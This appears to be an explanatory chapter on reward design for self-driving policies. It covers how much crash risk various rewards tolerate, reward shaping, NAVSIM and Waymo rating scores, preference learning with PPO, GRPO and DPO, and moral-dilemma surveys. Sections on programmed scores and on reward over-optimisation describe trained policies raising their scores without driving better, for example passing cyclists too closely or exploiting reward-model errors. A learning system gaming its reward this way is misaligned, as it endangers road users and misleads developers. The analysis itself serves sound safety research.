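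None of the nine rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest would allow a crash rate 2,000 times that of such a driver. These figures depend on assumed trip lengths and speeds, and they leave out the discounting that most of the papers used in training. Different assumptions would change the figures, but are very unlikely to change them by a factor of 2,000.

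Policies trained on such rewards drove tolerably partly because the designers tuned the weights. All eight research teams that described their process picked some weights, trained a policy, looked at how it drove and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. The resulting weights suit one algorithm, trained for a certain time on certain roads. A policy trained for longer or with a better algorithm may learn behaviour that scores higher and that the designer never saw.

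A reasonable argument for small collision penalties is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, and if every crash is heavily penalised, it learns to stay parked and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. Many recent systems already start with a policy that can drive, because they begin with imitation.

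### The price of a crash in a newer reward

That survey covers work published up to about 2020. A later example comes from Li and Okhrin, whose reward gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If q is the probability of a crash and the alternative is worth zero, the break-even point for hitting a vehicle is

25(1 − q) − 10q = 0, so q = 25/35, or about 71 per cent

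The break-even risk of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is 25/40, or 62.5 per cent. Counting only the terminal rewards, a trip can therefore be worth starting even if the car is more likely than not to hit a pedestrian. The extra five-point penalty for hitting vulnerable road users reflects a moral priority, but it lowers the tolerated risk by only nine percentage points. Leaving the road also carries a 15-point penalty, so running onto an empty verge is penalised more than hitting another car.

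The penalty would have to be about 250,000 points, instead of 10 or 15, to lower the tolerated risk to one crash in 10,000 trips.

The calculation omits two things, which have opposite effects. The first is the reward at each time step, which depends mainly on keeping to the desired speed. If the car receives this reward every tenth of a second, as the simulator's time step suggests, it can earn up to 7 points a second from speed alone. A stationary car earns nothing from speed or progress. A car that drives at the desired speed for more than about a second and a half therefore ends up with more points than if it had stayed still, even if it is certain to hit another vehicle.

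The second omission is a separate limit on expected harm, which applies during training alongside the reward and can rule out behaviour that the reward favours. The 71 per cent, which comes from only three numbers, therefore does not predict how the finished policy drives, but it does show how much the limit has to correct what the reward favours.

Expressing every term of the reward function in money would make its trade-offs easier to judge. Knox and colleagues point out that governments already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving eight seconds behind a cyclist is worth about 4.4 cents, which would justify no more than about a one in 260 million chance of killing the cyclist. The points in the first cyclist example justified a one in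 250 chance of a collision. Putting a monetary value on risk still doesn't settle who should bear it.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

If a car receives points only on arrival, an untrained policy may go through thousands of attempts without earning any. Designers therefore add hints, a practice called reward shaping. They might deduct points for straying from the lane centre or, as in one of the surveyed rewards, give half a point for overtaking. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. None of the eight papers they examined in detail separated the hints from the real goal, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two was about a racing game, and its designers noticed that their car stayed in the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line.

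Some hints are provably harmless. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, called the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. When these extras are discounted and added up over a trip, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(start) remains. That is the same whatever the car does, so it cannot make one policy better than another.

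If the potential is the number of metres covered, with no discounting, a car that drives 500 metres and crashes gains 500 points along the way and loses 500 when the trip ends. A car that arrives after a kilometre gains 1,000 and loses 1,000. Both totals are zero, so the points guide learning during the trip without making either outcome score higher. CARLA's progress term works the same way except that the car never loses the points at the end, so crashing halfway scores about 500 points more than staying parked.

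A lane-keeping penalty for every moment away from the lane centre fails the same test because it does not have this form. A car that gives a cyclist room is penalised throughout the pass. If the penalty is instead based on a potential equal to minus the distance from the centre, the car loses points when it moves out and regains them when it moves back. Without discounting, the loss and gain cancel exactly.

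Safe shaping preserves only the goal the designer wrote down, so if the underlying reward makes a 71 per cent chance of a crash acceptable, the shaped version does too.

### Programmed scores as rewards

By 2025 and 2026, many researchers had stopped inventing weights for each project and were training on the scores that benchmarks use to rank planners. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, takes a planned trajectory for the next four seconds and simulates the car following it while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The original version of its Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score is

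no at-fault collision × on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part of the PDM score lies between 0 and 1. Causing a collision with another road user makes the first factor zero, which makes the whole score zero regardless of progress. A parked car gets no credit for progress but full credit for everything else, so it scores 7/12 overall. Because the PDM score rates a parked car above a crash, it passes the check that seven of nine earlier rewards failed.

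It does less well on risk. Suppose that waiting behind the cyclist achieves 60 per cent of the reference progress, for a score of 10/12, and that a clean pass scores 1. The policy can't always predict from the camera images which passes will end in a collision. Passing therefore earns a higher score on average as long as fewer than one in six such passes do. If the alternative is staying completely still, passing scores higher on average up to a collision risk of 5/12, or about 42 per cent, in four seconds of driving.

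A policy can also raise its score in ways that don't make the driving better:

- The formula does not measure the gap to a cyclist. Passing at 20 centimetres scores the same as passing at 1.5 metres if the car touches nobody and the time-to-collision check raises no alarm.
- The simulation ends after four seconds. A plan can collect its points for progress while leaving the car beside the cyclist, with an oncoming van still too far away to count.
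- Other drivers cannot react. If the car cuts in and a recorded vehicle runs into it from behind, the rules generally don't count this as the car's fault.

Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show in *NORD* how much a policy can gain from training on this score. They first trained a vision-language model by imitation on 80,000 NAVSIM samples, which gave it a score of 76.66 out of 100. They then used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates eight trajectories for the same scene and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This raised the score only to 77.18, whereas a variant called Dr. GRPO raised it to 85.62.

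GRPO divides each trajectory's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, while Dr. GRPO does not. Suppose that in an easy scene half the trajectories score 0.95 and half score 0.93, while in a hard scene half score 0.9 and half crash and score 0. With the division, both scenes give advantages of +1 and −1, so a small difference in comfort counts as much in training as the difference between a safe turn and a collision. Without it, the advantages are ±0.01 in the easy scene and ±0.45 in the hard one. Designers therefore need to check how the training algorithm changes the effect of the reward weights, as well as the weights themselves.

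Dr. GRPO outscored GRPO on every component except progress, which suggests that the extra points didn't come from bolder driving. But Rawal and colleagues used the same formula for the reward and the NAVSIM test, so a higher score cannot show whether the policy also learned to pass cyclists too closely.

These later rewards suggest that practice has improved in places, though a few examples cannot replace a new survey. Designers more often keep harm separate from the reward or let a collision cancel everything else, but the risks they tolerate are still far higher than people would accept on a road. Some researchers now have language models write the reward terms, and those rewards need the same checks.

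### Coding severity into the reward

Most of the rewards so far treat one collision much like another. Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, make the penalty depend on how badly someone is likely to be hurt. Their reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

R = λ₁R_injury + λ₂R_passenger + λ₃R_damage + λ₄R_efficiency

The injury term uses a model based on French crash data to estimate the chance of a serious or fatal injury, given the impact speed and the vulnerability of whoever is hit. The passenger term penalises harsh braking, acceleration and steering. The damage term grows with the speed and angle of impact, and the efficiency term gives a small reward for progress.

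They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. It chose from nine actions, such as braking or steering left while accelerating. They tested it in CARLA on a broken traffic light, a cyclist who swerves into the car's lane, and a child who runs out after a ball from behind a parked vehicle. They repeated each scenario with small changes in starting positions and speeds.

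The policy slowed down at the broken light. When it could not avoid a collision there, it often took a side impact with another vehicle instead of hitting pedestrians or cyclists. It usually braked and steered away from the cyclist and the child, and when it still hit them, it did so at lower speeds. It also braked abruptly enough to risk being hit from behind, and sometimes stopped in the middle of an intersection. The abrupt braking may come partly from the list of actions, in which the brake is either fully on or off.

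Vakili and colleagues describe these results in words and do not give the number of runs or collisions. They also tuned the four weights by hand and did not publish them, so nobody else can calculate how much risk to a child a given amount of progress would outweigh in the reward. The reward may also double-count impact speed, because the injury and damage terms both rise with it.

Three scenarios are enough to show that a policy trained this way can produce the intended behaviour, and to expose faults such as the needless stops, but they cannot establish how often the policy fails. Even 300 independent runs of the child scenario without a collision would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate in that scenario is below about 1 per cent. Those runs would not test how the policy responds to a child on a scooter, or whether it slows down on an ordinary street where it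 should do so before anyone appears.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the severity term either. In the cyclist and child scenarios, Vakili and colleagues compare their policy with ones trained mainly for efficiency or progress, which would probably do worse than any policy with a substantial collision penalty. A better test would be to train the same network twice, once with the severity term and once with a flat penalty for every collision, and record whom each version hits and at what speed.

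## Learning a reward from comparisons and ratings of driving

Developers can work backwards from people's comparisons and ratings of trajectories to a reward that would explain them. They usually take six steps:

1. Choose scenes in which the driver has a real decision to make.
2. Generate several trajectories for each scene that differ in ways that matter.
3. Ask people to compare or rate the trajectories.
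4. Fit a reward model to their judgements.
5. Fine-tune the policy to raise its score under the reward model.
6. Ask people to judge the new policy's trajectories in scenes that played no part in training.

Researchers need to choose which scenes to use because most driving reveals no preference. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) wanted examples of distinct driving styles from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Labelling by hand was inefficient, so they used recordings of drivers taking over from the car to help find situations that reveal preferences.

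Developers have to choose the trajectories just as carefully. If every wide pass in the data is also slow, people's answers can't show whether they preferred the wider gap or the lower speed. To learn how people value the gap, a developer needs some pairs with equal speeds and different gaps, and others in which leaving a wider gap takes more time.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models fitted to comparisons use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength and assumes that a person picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

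P(A over B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the strength is set to exp(R), where R is the network's score for the trajectory. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Fitting then means finding the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product, and maximising it is the same as minimising the sum, over all pairs, of

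loss = −ln P(the option the rater chose)

Suppose the network scores a wide pass at 1.2 and a narrow one at 0.2. The difference is 1, so it predicts a 73 per cent chance, or 1/(1 + 0.37), that a rater will prefer the wide pass. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses the wide pass and 1.31 if the rater chooses the narrow one. Training changes each score in proportion to the probability the network gave the rejected pass. That probability is 0.27 when the rater makes the expected choice and 0.73 otherwise, so the unexpected choice changes the scores 2.7 times as much.

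Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A developer therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether either pass was acceptable. If raters see only passes at 20 and 40 centimetres, they will presumably prefer 40, and training will raise its score even if both are too close. A developer who adds a collision penalty to the learned score must also choose how many points to subtract for a collision, on a scale with no natural zero.

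The model also treats disagreement as noise. If 60 per cent of raters choose the quick pass, the fitted difference is about 0.41, whether every rater found the choice close or six in ten firmly liked the quick pass and the rest, perhaps those who cycle, found it frightening. Fine-tuning on that score favours the quick pass in both cases. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to record who gave each answer and ask the same people several times.

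Ratings avoid some of these problems because a rater can give every option in a scene a low score. The usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. A developer can also turn ratings into comparisons, and three rated trajectories give up to three pairs. This discards the size of the differences, but it stops a strict rater's 7 from counting as worse than a lenient rater's 8 in another scene.

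### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Every answer takes up someone's time, so it helps to ask the questions that will teach the most. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues worked out a way to do this for driving in 2017, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their reward was a weighted sum of features that they had chosen in advance, such as keeping to a lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. Each answer makes some combinations of weights less plausible. Their algorithm generates the two trajectories that maximise

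min(share of plausible weights removed if the person picks A, share removed if the person picks B)

so that even the less informative answer removes as much as possible.

Suppose the only unknown is how many seconds of delay a person would accept to give a cyclist one more metre, and any value from 0 to 8 is equally plausible. If we ask whether the extra metre is worth half a second, the person will probably say yes, which removes only a sixteenth of the range. If we ask about four seconds, either answer removes half. Five questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to a quarter of a second, if the answers are reliable. Real answers are noisy, so the algorithm lowers the probability of values that conflict with an answer instead of deleting them.

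Sadigh and colleagues tested this in a simple driving simulator with one other car on the road. They first simulated people with known reward weights, and the estimates approached those weights after fewer questions than with randomly chosen pairs. They then fitted rewards to real people's answers in a small user study.

In 2019, Erdem Bıyık, Sadigh and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this method. If answers are noisy, a pair of identical trajectories scores very well on this measure, because each answer is equally likely and appears to remove half the weights, even though neither answer provides any information. Their replacement chooses the question whose answer is expected to provide the most information, and people also tend to find these questions easier.

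A weighted sum can only learn the importance of features on its list. If the list omits how long the car follows close behind a bicycle, the model can't learn that people dislike this, however many answers they give. A neural reward model that takes in the whole trajectory does not have this limit, but calculating what it has yet to learn is harder. Instead, researchers can train several reward models on the same answers and ask people about the pairs on which the models disagree most. Paul Christiano and colleagues did this in their 2017 work on learning from comparisons and found that it made the results worse on some tasks.

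### Updating the policy without losing its driving skill

Once there is a reward model, the policy can generate trajectories, receive scores for them and adjust its probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how much each adjustment can gain. It uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward the policy would normally get. The advantage, A, is how far the actual reward exceeds that prediction. If ρ is the trajectory's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability before the update, PPO maximises the average of

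min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a round of training has raised the probability of a good trajectory, or cut the probability of a bad one, by 20 per cent. If an update has made a bad trajectory more likely, the minimum keeps the full penalty so that training can reverse the change.

GRPO compares trajectories within a group and keeps the usual clipping, but needs no critic. Li and colleagues chose it because a critic has its own settings to tune and needs time to catch up with a policy that can already drive.

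Many small steps can still take a policy a long way from where it began, so trainers often add a penalty for the total distance:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the trajectories τ that the policy π generates, where π₀ is the starting policy. It is zero if the two policies are the same. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

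π(τ) is proportional to π₀(τ) × exp(R(τ)/β)

Of the two passes, the wide one scores 1.2 and the other 0.2. If the starting policy chooses each half the time, the best policy picks the wide pass 73 per cent of the time when β is 1, 92 per cent when β is 0.4, and almost always when β is 0.1.

The penalty also guards against mistakes in the reward model. If the starting policy would produce a bizarre manoeuvre once in a million attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it one point above everything else, the effect on the trained policy depends on β. With β at 0.4, the policy produces the manoeuvre about once in 80,000 attempts. With β at 0.1, it does so about once in 50 attempts, and with β at 0.04, it does almost nothing else.

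Rowe and colleagues set the penalty weight β to 0.04 for Poutine, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 0.4 in *DriveMA*, and Rawal and colleagues left the penalty out. These values aren't directly comparable because the methods rescale rewards differently.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the best policy above and solves for the reward:

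R(τ) = β × ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) + a constant for the scene

Both trajectories in a pair come from the same scene, so the constant cancels when this is put into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rater preferred A, the loss is

−ln of 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

The formula uses only probabilities that the policy can calculate, so a developer can train directly on the recorded pairs. At the start of training, the two policies are identical, so the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the rater prefers A. If β is 1, doubling the probability of A and halving the probability of B raises that chance to 80 per cent.

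DPO is simpler to run than PPO, but it learns only from pairs that have already been ranked. Its loss depends on the probability of the preferred trajectory A relative to that of the rejected trajectory B, so training can lower both probabilities as long as B's falls faster. The policy then produces other trajectories more often, including some that no rater has seen. The rankings also don't have to come from people, and DriveDPO uses computed pairs.

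### TrajHF and a preference for aggressive driving

TrajHF, a system built by Li and colleagues, departs far from the six steps but still counts as learning from human feedback. They sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to define or train methods for finding situations that reveal driving style, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. Rules then picked out the moments when the car changed speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips of driving that annotators considered aggressive, including 3,835 for training.

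The policy is a diffusion model, which produces a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in ten steps. Li and colleagues first trained it on up to six million ordinary driving samples. They then had it generate eight trajectories per scene and rewarded each one for being close to the aggressive human driver's trajectory, weighting the average and final distances equally. People's preferences entered through the choice of which drives to copy, not through a reward model fitted to comparisons.

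A second term in the loss rewarded the policy for keeping a high probability on what it would have done before fine-tuning. On the aggressive test clips, reinforcement learning cut the policy's mean distance from the human trajectory by about 25 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for ordinary imitation of the same clips. On normal driving, the reinforcement-trained policy ended up 13 per cent closer to the human driver than before fine-tuning, while the imitation-trained one ended up 18 per cent further away. This is an advantage for reinforcement learning, since learning a new style shouldn't make a car worse at normal driving.

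Li and colleagues also collected fresh human judgements, which many driving studies skip. Five professional annotators compared trajectories from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better matched the aggressive style. The reinforcement-trained policy was better or equal in 75 per cent of cases and the imitation-trained one in 65 per cent. However, "better or equal" counts ties as successes, so an unchanged policy would score 100 per cent. It is more informative that annotators preferred the original policy to the reinforcement-trained one in about 25 per cent of cases and to the imitation-trained one in about 35 per cent. The original policy had also clearly missed the desired style in all 199 test clips, which left more room for improvement than in a random sample.

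TrajHF's best-known result is a score of 93.95 on the NAVSIM benchmark. In that test, the policy generated 100 candidate trajectories and a selection step chose among them. Li and colleagues did not use the Li Auto data for the test and report no human feedback in it, so the score does not measure the effect of training on feedback.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the car encounters pedestrians or cyclists ahead in its lane, a parked vehicle and an approaching car. Before fine-tuning, the policy stayed behind the pedestrians or cyclists. Afterwards it moved into the opposite lane to pass them, which the researchers present as more efficient and closer to what the human driver did. The pass may have been safe, but the annotators judged whether the driving was suitably aggressive, and nobody asked them whether the people being overtaken would have accepted the risk. The same method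 could teach patience if the developer collected patient drives, so the ethics of the resulting policy depend largely on the instructions to raters and the choice of examples.

### Waymo's rated scenes

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset gives human ratings their largest role in recent driving research. Xu and colleagues collected 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, recorded by eight cameras around the car. That makes about 22 hours, although they give the total as about 12. They used 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for a test set whose answers Waymo keeps hidden. Only the validation ratings are public, so researchers who want to train on human judgements have 479 scenes and 1,437 rated trajectories.

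To find rare events, Xu and colleagues combined fixed rules with a language model that could also process images. In one check on 6.4 million miles of driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30 per cent of what it found, leaving roughly 0.03 per cent of the total. The segments fall into 11 categories, including construction, intersections, pedestrians, cut-ins and debris. The cyclist category covers groups of riders and riders who lose control near the car. The dataset was not built to find ordinary cases of passing a cyclist on a quiet road, which cars face far more often.

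Raters judged each five-second trajectory on five criteria:

- **Safety:** whether it leads to a collision, a near miss or another unsafe condition.
- **Legality:** whether it follows traffic law, including the rules for emergency vehicles.
- **Reaction time:** whether the car responds soon enough.
- **Braking:** whether it brakes needlessly, suddenly or too cautiously.
- **Efficiency:** whether it hesitates, changes lanes without need or overreacts to something distant.

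Each of the three trajectories in a scene gets a score from 0 to 10. The best always scores at least 6, the minimum for a plan that Waymo regards as safe and feasible, while the other two often score much lower. This spread is useful for training because a policy needs examples of both good and bad driving.

The rating tool could distort the scores because it lets raters move through the scene and see how each trajectory would fit with what other road users did next. A pass that would have been dangerous if a cyclist had swerved can look fine to a rater who knows the cyclist rode straight. Risk depends on what might have happened, so raters would need clear instructions to disregard the outcome.

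### How the Rater Feedback Score works

A new policy will almost never produce exactly the trajectory that somebody rated. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives credit for being close. It compares the plan with each rated trajectory three and five seconds ahead, and allows the following errors at full speed:

| Time ahead | Sideways | Lengthwise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
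| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These limits shrink at lower speeds. If v is the initial speed of the rated trajectory in metres per second, the multiplier is 0.5 below 1.4, 1 from 11 upwards, and in between

0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6

Let m be the larger of two ratios: the sideways error divided by its limit, and the lengthwise error divided by its limit. For a trajectory that people rated s, the plan receives

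s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

A plan inside both limits gets the full rating, and one at twice the limit gets a tenth of it. At three and five seconds, the highest result among the three rated trajectories counts. The plan's score is the average of those two results, or 4 if the average is lower. The benchmark score is the mean of the 11 category averages.

Suppose a rater gave 10 to a trajectory that passes a cyclist at 8 metres per second (18 miles per hour) with a gap of 1.5 metres. At that speed the sideways limit is 0.84 metres after three seconds and 1.52 metres after five. A plan that runs 0.8 metres closer, leaving a gap of only 0.7 metres, still scores 10. A plan that runs 1.2 metres closer at both times, leaving 0.3 metres, scores 3.8 at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of 6.9. Even if the close pass were one of the other two rated trajectories, with a rating of 2, the plan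 would keep the higher score because the formula takes the maximum. The RFS can therefore miss differences in the gap that the rater may have judged carefully.

The floor of 4 also gives a plan that turns the wrong way the same score as one that hits a pedestrian. If waiting is worth 9 and a good pass 10, a policy that can't tell whether a pass will be good scores higher on average by passing, as long as the chance of a disastrous pass is below one in six. If waiting is worth 8, the limit is one in three. Human ratings have not removed the risk problem in hand-written rewards, because someone still chose the scale.

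Despite this, the RFS has clear strengths. It can reward both waiting and passing when both are reasonable, whereas the older measure, average distance from the recorded drive, penalises a policy for waiting if the recorded driver passed. Xu and colleagues found that the two measures were only mildly related across 19 systems. The RFS also works in scenes with a flock of birds or a falling scooter, where the rules behind the PDM score barely apply. To validate the RFS, Xu and colleagues showed that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model training on rare scenes, more cameras and several attempts per scene. A valid score would be expected to rise with these changes, but this is weaker evidence than asking new raters whether they prefer the higher-scoring plans.

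### How much the ratings have added

Rowe and colleagues report that the recorded drives, some by people and others by Waymo's own software, score 8.13 out of 10 on the validation scenes. They lose points either because the driving was flawed or because it was good in a way that none of the three rated trajectories covered. Poutine already scored 8.12 on the same scenes before any reinforcement learning.

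The reinforcement learning that added 0.08 to Poutine's hidden-test score took 2,000 steps, or 12 hours on four processors, with eight trajectories per scene. Besides the RFS, the reward included only a check that the output was in the right format. In a separate check, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the rated scenes, and the policy also improved on the other 63, so it had not just memorised the ratings.

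The gain in *DriveMA* was larger. This system first outputs a short decision, such as "accelerate", and then a trajectory. Zheng and colleagues found that the two often disagreed. At a green light, for example, the model could output "accelerate" and then a trajectory that stayed put. They rewarded the decision for matching what the recorded driver did, and the trajectory for its RFS and for carrying out the decision. For their smaller model, the score rose from 7.893 to 8.060. With the RFS as the only reward, it reached 8.009, so the human ratings account for about 0.12 of the 0.17 gain if the RFS reward is counted first. Standard GRPO, which gives every part of the output the same combined reward, reached 7.978.

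Other improvements have mattered at least as much as the ratings. Adding 83 hours of Japanese driving to Poutine's earlier training raised its validation score by 0.17. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, gained 0.33 over their own version of an earlier planner by giving each candidate trajectory detailed image data from along its path. The gain from ratings took only 479 scenes, though, and a developer would struggle to match it with 479 more recorded drives.

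*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) has the best published hidden-test score as of late 2026, 8.135, up from *DriveMA*'s 8.079. It uses Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning. Seo and Joa left the model unchanged and trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the written reasoning influences each of the ten steps that produce a trajectory. On 358 validation scenes kept out of training, the controller raised the score from 8.236 to 8.303, so most of the performance came from the original model.

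| System | Source | Hidden-test RFS | Use of human ratings | NAVSIM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | Seo and Joa | 8.135 | Not clear for the controller | None reported |
| GGDriver | Sun and colleagues | 8.110 | Trains a scorer that picks among 64 plans | Parts of the PDM score |
| DriveMA, larger model | Zheng and colleagues | 8.079 | RFS is part of the reward | PDM score |
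| Poutine | Rowe and colleagues | 7.986 | RFS is the main reward | None reported |
| NORD | Rawal and colleagues | 7.709 | RFS is the main reward | PDM score |

The controller's entry is unclear because Seo and Joa define its training score only as a comparison with the recorded drive and do not say which score they used for the Waymo scenes.

GGDriver's scorer learns to predict the RFS of each candidate plan, and the car follows the candidate with the highest prediction. The scorer is in effect a reward model, although Sun and colleagues describe GGDriver as pure imitation learning without one. It is used to choose between plans instead of to retrain the policy. The last column also shows how readily researchers replace human ratings with a formula. Three of these teams used much the same method to train on human ratings for Waymo's benchmark and on programmed scores for NAVSIM.

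Small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance. If scores vary from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, close to the gap between 8.079 and 8.135. The comparison is more precise than this suggests because both systems were tested on the same scenes, but none of these papers gives a margin of error for its test score. The 8.135 test score also doesn't show that the system matched the recorded drives, because their score of 8.13 comes from the validation scenes. Before reinforcement learning, Poutine scored 0.21 lower on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. All of these scores are open-loop.

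Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works better with the RFS as its reward than with distance from the recorded drive. They compare Poutine with AutoVLA, which used the distance reward and scored 7.556. The conclusion is plausible, but the two systems also differed in their training data and written reasoning. A fair test would train the same starting policy once with each reward.

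### When a higher score stops meaning better driving

A reward model is most accurate for trajectories like those that raters judged. Reinforcement learning searches for the trajectories that score highest, including ones that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call the result reward over-optimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the driving stops improving or gets worse in the ways people care about.

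Some of this happens even without an obvious loophole. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks the trajectory with the highest predicted score out of 8, its predicted score averages 2.0 but its true quality averages only 1.0. With 100 trajectories, the averages are 3.5 and 1.8. The chosen trajectory is better, but the overestimate grows from 1.0 to 1.8. If the reward model makes rare, very large errors, a wider search can select mostly trajectories with those errors.

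Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its answers, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Training the smaller models on more comparisons or making them larger reduced the problem.

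The evidence from driving is more limited. When Zheng and colleagues trained on the RFS alone, the overall score rose by 0.12, while the score on Waymo's hand-picked hardest scenes fell from 7.19 to 7.15, which could be chance. The share of trajectories consistent with the model's own decision fell from 91.3 to 88.5 per cent, but rose to 98.8 per cent when they also rewarded consistency. In TrajHF, fine-tuning reduced the measured variety of the policy's trajectories by 29 per cent on the aggressive clips. A less varied policy has fewer alternatives if its favoured manoeuvre is a mistake, though it isn't necessarily worse.

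The most common remedy is to keep the policy near its starting behaviour. Li and colleagues tested five weights for the term that does this in TrajHF. A weight of 0.001 gave the smallest mean distance from the human trajectory, while a weight of 0.1 and no term at all both did slightly worse. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Keeping the policy near its starting behaviour limits the damage from the reward model's errors but can't correct them, and if the starting policy already passes cyclists too closely, it helps preserve that behaviour.

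Another option is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that a trajectory scores well only if every model rates it highly. This helps when the models make different errors, but they may all make the same one if every rater saw the same hindsight view of the scene. Developers can also keep a limit on collision risk outside the learned reward, so that a high rating cannot override it.

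Collecting new judgements addresses the cause more directly. The developer shows raters what the updated policy does, adds their answers to the data and refits the reward model. If the policy has learned to score well by stopping beside the cyclist, raters will see it and mark it down. Waymo's public ratings can't be used this way because they cover the same three trajectories per scene however much the policy changes.

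Developers also need a reasonable sample of fresh judgements to decide when to stop. If annotators compare the old and new policies on 199 independent clips and split about evenly, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly seven percentage points. Reducing it to five takes about 385 clips. To check whether the policy still gives cyclists enough room, a developer needs that many clips with cyclists in them.

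## Training on moral judgements about unavoidable collisions

Some researchers collect human judgements about unavoidable crashes in which every manoeuvre hurts someone, including through very large surveys of opinion on self-driving cars. A few groups now train policies on these judgements, in two cases by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's choices. The judgements reveal little about routine decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

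### Approving of the sacrifice but not buying the car

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents. In one survey of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval averaged 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

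Similar respondents were reluctant to buy a car that minimised casualties. In a survey of 259 people, who imagined riding with a companion such as a family member, the median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers whatever the harm to others. In another survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 to 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law could lead to more deaths overall if it delayed the spread of cars that crash less often.

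The respondents earned 25 cents each and did not necessarily represent the US population. The scenarios involved no uncertainty about who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that opinions on such a new subject may change.

The surveys show developers how much the wording of the question affects the reward. Training will favour sacrificing one passenger for ten pedestrians if raters say which car acted more morally, but it may well favour protecting the passenger if the same raters say which car they would rather ride in.

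### Forty million choices

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) presented dilemmas like these to anyone who visited their website. Visitors chose whether a car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

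Because the factors varied independently, Awad and colleagues could estimate each one's effect with the others averaged out. They measured each effect as the probability of sparing one kind of character minus the probability of sparing the opposite kind. For age the difference was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group in roughly three dilemmas out of four. The other strong preferences were for sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer. Visitors only weakly preferred staying on course to swerving.

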